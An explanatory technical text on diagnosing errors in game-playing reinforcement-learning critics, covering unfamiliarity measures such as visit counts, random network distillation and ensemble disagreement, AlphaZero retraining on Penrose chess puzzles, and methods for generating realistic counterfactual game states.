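Every shift should be zero under perfect play. In this program's own games, the correct shift might differ slightly from zero, because the program wastes turns and filling the dead cells removes a chance to do so. Because of those wasted turns, the critic's training games probably included many boards with stones on dead cells, so unfamiliarity with such boards would be a poor explanation for a large shift.

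On a 9 by 9 board, a researcher could also find out which estimate is wrong when the two differ. MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to that size, so the researcher could use it to find who wins the original position. The added stones don't change the winner, so the same player wins the edited position.

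## Testing whether the critic lacked training on such states

When a reference value shows that a critic's value shift is wrong, researchers usually suspect that the edit made a state unlike any in the critic's games and that the network extrapolated badly. If so, the critic will probably misjudge similar edited states too, and training on such states should help. Otherwise, the critic may misjudge ordinary states in the same way. Researchers can test the explanation by measuring how unfamiliar the edited state is, or by training the program on such states and checking whether the error disappears.

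### Visit counts and distances

The simplest measure of unfamiliarity is a visit count, the number of times the edited state occurs in the saved training games. This works in tic-tac-toe, where Grupen and colleagues found the largest errors on rarely visited states. In chess, few middlegame positions occur twice, so an ordinary position and a bizarre one usually both get a count of zero. Coarser counts, such as the number of training positions with the same pieces, avoid the zeros but depend on what the researcher chooses to count. For example, deleting a knight from a blocked position may leave a common set of pieces in a very rare pawn structure, which a count based only on pieces would miss.

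A state can also come up in play without being used to train the network. In the larger of their two training set-ups, Zahavy and colleagues kept only a random 10% of the positions from each game. The count should therefore include only the positions used in training.

Random network distillation provides a graded substitute for a count. The researcher fixes a network g with random weights and trains a second network u to copy its output on the training states. On a new state, the squared difference (u(s) − g(s))² tends to be larger the less the state resembles those in training, because u was not trained to match g there. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures myopic because they reflect how new the state is, not the uncertainty in the returns that follow it.

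Another option is to measure distance inside the critic. The layers before the output turn each state s into a list of numbers h(s), the network's internal features. The researcher finds the training state x with the most similar list:

d(s′) = min over x of ‖h(s′) − h(x)‖

The distance from the edited state to its nearest training state has no natural scale, so it needs to be compared with the same distance for unedited states from games kept out of training. If 99% of those states are within 2.0 of a training state and the edited state is 5.0 away from its nearest one, the edit has produced an unusual state.

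The measure fails when the network's internal features don't depend on what the edit changed. In the key-and-lantern example, one possible critic based its value entirely on the lantern. If the lantern is its only internal feature, removing the key doesn't change its features, so the distance to the nearest training state is zero even though the critic returns 1 and the true value is 0.

### Disagreement between separately trained critics

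An ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random weights. The researcher trains K of them and measures how much their estimates vary:

σ²(s) = (1/K) Σ (vₖ(s) − v̄(s))²

Here vₖ is the estimate of critic k and v̄ is the average. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) explains informally that this works because networks with different starting weights tend to reach different solutions, which give more varied outputs on unseen inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how critics' values are therefore similar where data are plentiful but vary where data are scarce.

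For an edit, disagreement among critics about the shift matters more than disagreement about the value of either state. Suppose three critics value the original state at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 and the edited state at 0.10, 0.00 and −0.10. They disagree about both states, but all three give a shift of −0.50. Training the critics on the same saved games also helps. If each critic generates its own games, it learns to predict the results of a different player, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the players.

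*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how to separate a lack of knowledge, which more training can reduce, from randomness in the returns, which it can't. The method uses several critics that each predict a whole distribution of returns. Differences between their distributions reflect the lack of knowledge, and the spread of their average distribution reflects the randomness. If ten critics all give a sharp position equal chances of a win and a loss, the result is very uncertain, but their agreement gives no sign that they lacked training on it.

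However, agreement doesn't show that the critics are right. Suppose many critics train on the key-and-lantern data, and their starting weights are drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Training preserves the difference between a critic's starting weights, so the estimates for a player with only the key average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The true value is 1, about seven standard deviations away. The critics agree because they all split the credit between the key and the lantern in nearly the same way.

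Theory suggests that this problem is general. Zanger and colleagues give a formula for how much infinitely wide networks disagree after training on fixed targets. It depends on the training inputs but not the targets, so if the same games had ended with different results, the networks' average estimate would change but their disagreement would not. In this setting, an ensemble measures how tightly the training inputs constrain the networks' output, and can't detect when the networks generalise in a way that doesn't suit the game.

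Ensembles can also agree too closely inside gaps in the data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on clusters of points in a small artificial task, and the networks' disagreement collapsed in the gaps between clusters. An edited state that combines familiar parts in a new way may be more like a point in such a gap than one far outside the data.

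Their remedy adds a fixed random function gₖ to each trainable network fₖ, so that the estimate is fₖ + gₖ. Training makes fₖ cancel gₖ where there are data, but the differences between the random functions remain elsewhere. Disagreement still collapsed when gₖ was a small random ReLU network, the usual choice. When gₖ was built from random cosine waves, disagreement grew with distance from the data. This requires a meaningful distance between inputs, which exists for cart speeds but is harder to define in chess, where a blocked position and an open one can differ by a single pawn.

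Diaz-Bone and colleagues then tested the disagreement measure in a simulated task, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They estimated how often a partly trained policy visited each region and used this to label a fixed set of states as familiar or unfamiliar. They checked how well disagreement separated the two groups and how closely it tracked the critic's real error.

Standard training did worse on both checks than a modified version, across a range of random functions. When a critic learns from its own later estimates, the random function leaks into its target, so that the reward r effectively becomes

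r + γg(next state) − g(current state)

The modified version trains separate parts of the network on the reward and on the random function. A critic that learns from finished games doesn't have this leak. But the result shows that a training detail can make the same kind of uncertainty estimate better or worse, so it makes sense to test any unfamiliarity score this way before using it to explain an error.

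Training many critics takes a lot of compute. Zanger and colleagues instead propose training a single network to reproduce a fixed random value function through the same kind of updates a critic uses. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this network's error equals the variance of an ensemble. In grid-world experiments, the method performed about as well as large ensembles. Like ensemble variance, the error can't be used to detect a mistake that every member of the ensemble would share.

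### Training on the positions the program got wrong

Retraining tests the cause more directly, because it gives the critic the missing experience. Zahavy and colleagues did this with a set of 53 chess positions that are hard for computers, including fortresses, blocked positions, and two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose and many edited versions of them. In the original Penrose position, White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. White can still draw, because the black rooks and queen are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares.

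A position counted as solved if the program's value after a search of one million simulations was close enough to the correct result. AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the set, or about two positions. The researchers then trained it again, starting half of its self-play games from the normal position and half from puzzle positions. They did not give it the answers, so it had to learn them from the results of its own games.

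| Training | Positions tested | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | Full set | 3.64% |
| Self-play from the puzzles as well | Full set | 96.23% |
| Self-play from 36 randomly chosen positions | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| Self-play from the 36 positions outside the original Penrose family | The 17 in that family | 11.76% |
| Self-play from the puzzles, with more exploration and varied half-move clocks | Full set | 100% |

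The main text describes the fourth test as training on one Penrose position and testing on another. According to the appendix, the training set also contained the fortresses and blocked positions, and the program still solved only two of the 17.

Two pictured positions show how the values changed. In one, White has two legal moves, and both draw. In the other, the original Penrose position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses with any other move.

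| Position | Raw value before | Searched value before | Both values after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drawing moves | White wins | Draw | Draw |
| Original Penrose position | White wins | White loses | Draw for king moves to light squares, loss for the rest |

Search corrected the value in one position but replaced the original error with a different one in the other. The raw error in the Penrose position is odd because a piece count would favor Black. It looks more like arbitrary extrapolation than overvaluing material.

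Varying the starting half-move clock brought the score to 100%. The retrained program's puzzle games originally began with the clock at 0, so a fortress had to hold for 100 plies before the game ended in a draw. One mistake in that time could produce a misleading result. The researchers added copies of the positions with the clock at 20, 40, 60 and 80. From 80, the draw is only 20 plies away, so the program can discover it much more easily. The other changes, which included more random move choices, had left the score at 96.23%, two positions short of 100%.

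### What recovery after retraining shows

The retrained network had the same design as the original and learned from the results of its own games, so a network of this design can represent the right values and self-play can teach them. The 11.76% is a control showing that practice on strange positions in general wasn't enough, and that the program needed games from the same family of positions.

The 88.24% is weaker evidence than it seems. In the solutions that Zahavy and colleagues list, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 86.8%. The split was random, and most of the held-out positions had close relatives in the training set. The program could have scored about 15 out of 17, its actual score, by recognising each position's family and answering "draw".

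It hadn't learned to call every strange position a draw, though. In the original Penrose family, 15 of the 17 positions are draws, and it solved only two. Its 96.23% score on the full set is 51 correct answers, so it must have solved at least five of the seven positions that aren't draws, but it had trained on all of those.

A test of value shifts should therefore focus on edits that change the result. The appendix has a good example in another of the Penrose positions, where Black's king is shut in on the a-file by its own pieces and White's pawns. The table gives the effect of some edits for White, according to the researchers' analysis.

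| Edit | Result after the edit | True shift for White |
|---|---|---|
| Add a black bishop on f7 | Draw | 0 |
| Remove the black bishop on e6 | White wins | +1 |
| Remove the black bishop on c8 | White loses | −1 |

Removing the bishop on c8 helps Black because it opens an escape route for the king. A program that had only memorised "this family is drawn" would give a shift of zero for all three edits and be right about one. The scoring also allows errors large enough to matter for shifts. Zahavy and colleagues give two tolerances, 0.25 and 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.25, each value can be off by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the shift between two "solved" positions could be wrong by as much as 1.

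The low starting score may also overstate how much these particular positions mattered, because it comes from a faster and weaker training set-up. With the full set-up, which never started games from the puzzles, AlphaZero solved 40.88% of the set with the same number of simulations and 45.28% with 100 million. Unless the experiments used different tolerances, better ordinary training fixed a large share of the errors.

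Stockfish 15 solved 56.6% of the positions with 20 minutes for each, so a strong engine wouldn't have been a safe reference either. A web version of Stockfish evaluated the original Penrose position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. It would therefore have shown a large effect from the second bishop when the true shift was zero.

Retraining changes how the program plays as well as its critic. Before retraining, the program gave all its legal moves in the original Penrose position about the same probability, and most moves other than the correct king moves lose. If the program often played a losing move in self-play, White's policy value was below a draw. After retraining, the program could hold the position, so the policy value rose. Some of the change in the critic's estimate may therefore reflect better play instead of a better prediction of the same play.

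A stricter test would retrain only the critic and let the old network keep choosing the moves. The researcher plays rollouts from a sample of edited states and trains a copy of the critic on the results. A second copy trains on the same number of extra games from ordinary states. Both copies then estimate the value shifts for new edits of the same kind. If the error shrinks much more in the copy trained on edited states, the original critic's error was probably caused by a lack of training on such states.

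If the error doesn't shrink, missing training coverage could still be the cause, because the new games may not contain the right moves. On a separate set of multi-move puzzles, self-play from the puzzles' starting positions raised the share solved from 11.76% to 76.47%. The share rose to 88.23% when games could also start partway through a solution, and to 94.11% with more random move choices. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the program had lacked both exploration and the ability to generalise.

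### Keeping the edited state familiar

Researchers can also try to avoid the problem by making edits that resemble real play. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to draw altered Atari screens. Their aim was to explain an agent's choice of action by finding a small change to the screen that would make the agent act differently. The method works in three steps:

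1. One network compresses the screen into 16 numbers and learns to leave out information about the agent's action.
2. A search starts from the agent's internal features for that screen and moves them as little as possible until another action becomes likely.
3. A generator combines the 16 numbers with the new action probabilities and draws a complete screen.

The search runs in a compressed space learned from the agent's features in normal play, which is meant to keep the results realistic but doesn't always do so. In Seaquest, where the player controls one submarine, the generator drew a screen with two, one in each place the submarine could plausibly be. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that the training data never contained two submarines.

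Thirty people rated screens from Space Invaders for realism on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified generator 1.93. The difference between real and generated screens wasn't statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a point, that doesn't show they were equally realistic. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished. A viewer might not notice a missing shot, but it could change the player's prospects, so the screen would contain a second, unintended edit.

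Olson and colleagues also tried using only real screens. They searched 25 million recorded frames for those where the agent took a different action, and chose the one closest to the original in the agent's internal features. Every result was a genuine game state, but a real state is of limited use if too much else has changed, and many of these had enemies added or removed across the screen. Among people who saw the generated screens, the share who correctly identified an agent that couldn't see its own ship rose from 57% to 90%. Among those who saw the real screens, it fell from 63% to 47%, though that drop could be due to chance.

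*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) requires the edited state to be reachable by play. It searches forward from the original state under the game's rules, preferring paths that are short, likely under the agent's policy, and reliable in producing the desired action despite chance events. In a small grid world, all the states it found were realistic, compared with 76% for a generative method. With a poorly trained agent, the generative method's share fell to 47%.

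Because of this requirement, RACCER found a suitable state in only 75.4% of cases in the grid world and 80.75% in FrozenLake, while the generative method always returned some state. In most of RACCER's failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

Neither method measures value shifts, but a researcher could adapt RACCER's search to look for a state without a certain piece instead of one where the agent would choose a different action. The path to that state would supply a real history for AlphaZero's input. But several moves would separate the two states, so the value shift would include the effects of any other changes along the way. It may be better to compare two states reached a few moves after the same earlier state, one with the piece and one without it.

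A reachable state may still be unfamiliar to the critic. Players could reach the chess starting position without the b1 knight, but they hardly ever do. RACCER's preference for likely actions only partly addresses this. The paths it chose in the grid world had an average probability of about 0.21 under the agent's policy, by Gajcin and Dusparic's measure.

### When familiarity doesn't predict accuracy

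A critic can be wrong about a state it has seen many times. Zanger and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which the recorded agent always takes action a. A researcher wants the value of a different policy, which takes the untried action b in the third state. The critic has no data on what follows, so its estimate for b is a guess. If that guess is off by 1 and the discount factor is 0.7, the estimate for the second state is off by 0.7 and the estimate for the first by 0.49. Both states are in the data, so counting visits would not reveal these errors.

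Critics trained on finished games have a different problem, because each game provides only one noisy result. If a state occurs in 100 independent games and the results have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of 0.08. The network also learns from similar states, which usually reduces the noise but can bias the estimate when a small detail decides the game.

An unfamiliar state can be easy to value. A critic that has never seen a player with five queens against a bare king will probably still predict a win, and it will be right in nearly every such position. Mészáros and colleagues' chess transformer solved almost as many puzzles on the kinds of board they had excluded from training as on ordinary ones. A critic can also be right by accident. If its estimates drift towards zero on unfamiliar states, it will look accurate on a set made up mostly of draws.

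An unfamiliarity score therefore can't replace a reference value, but it can help explain errors found by comparing the critic with one. The researcher can group edited pairs by score and check whether the average error in the shift rises with the score. Unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play, which would produce the same trend. Reflecting chess positions that have no castling rights avoids this problem, because each copy is exactly as hard as its original under perfect play. If the critic's error is no larger on the unfamiliar copies than on the originals, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for its errors on other edits.
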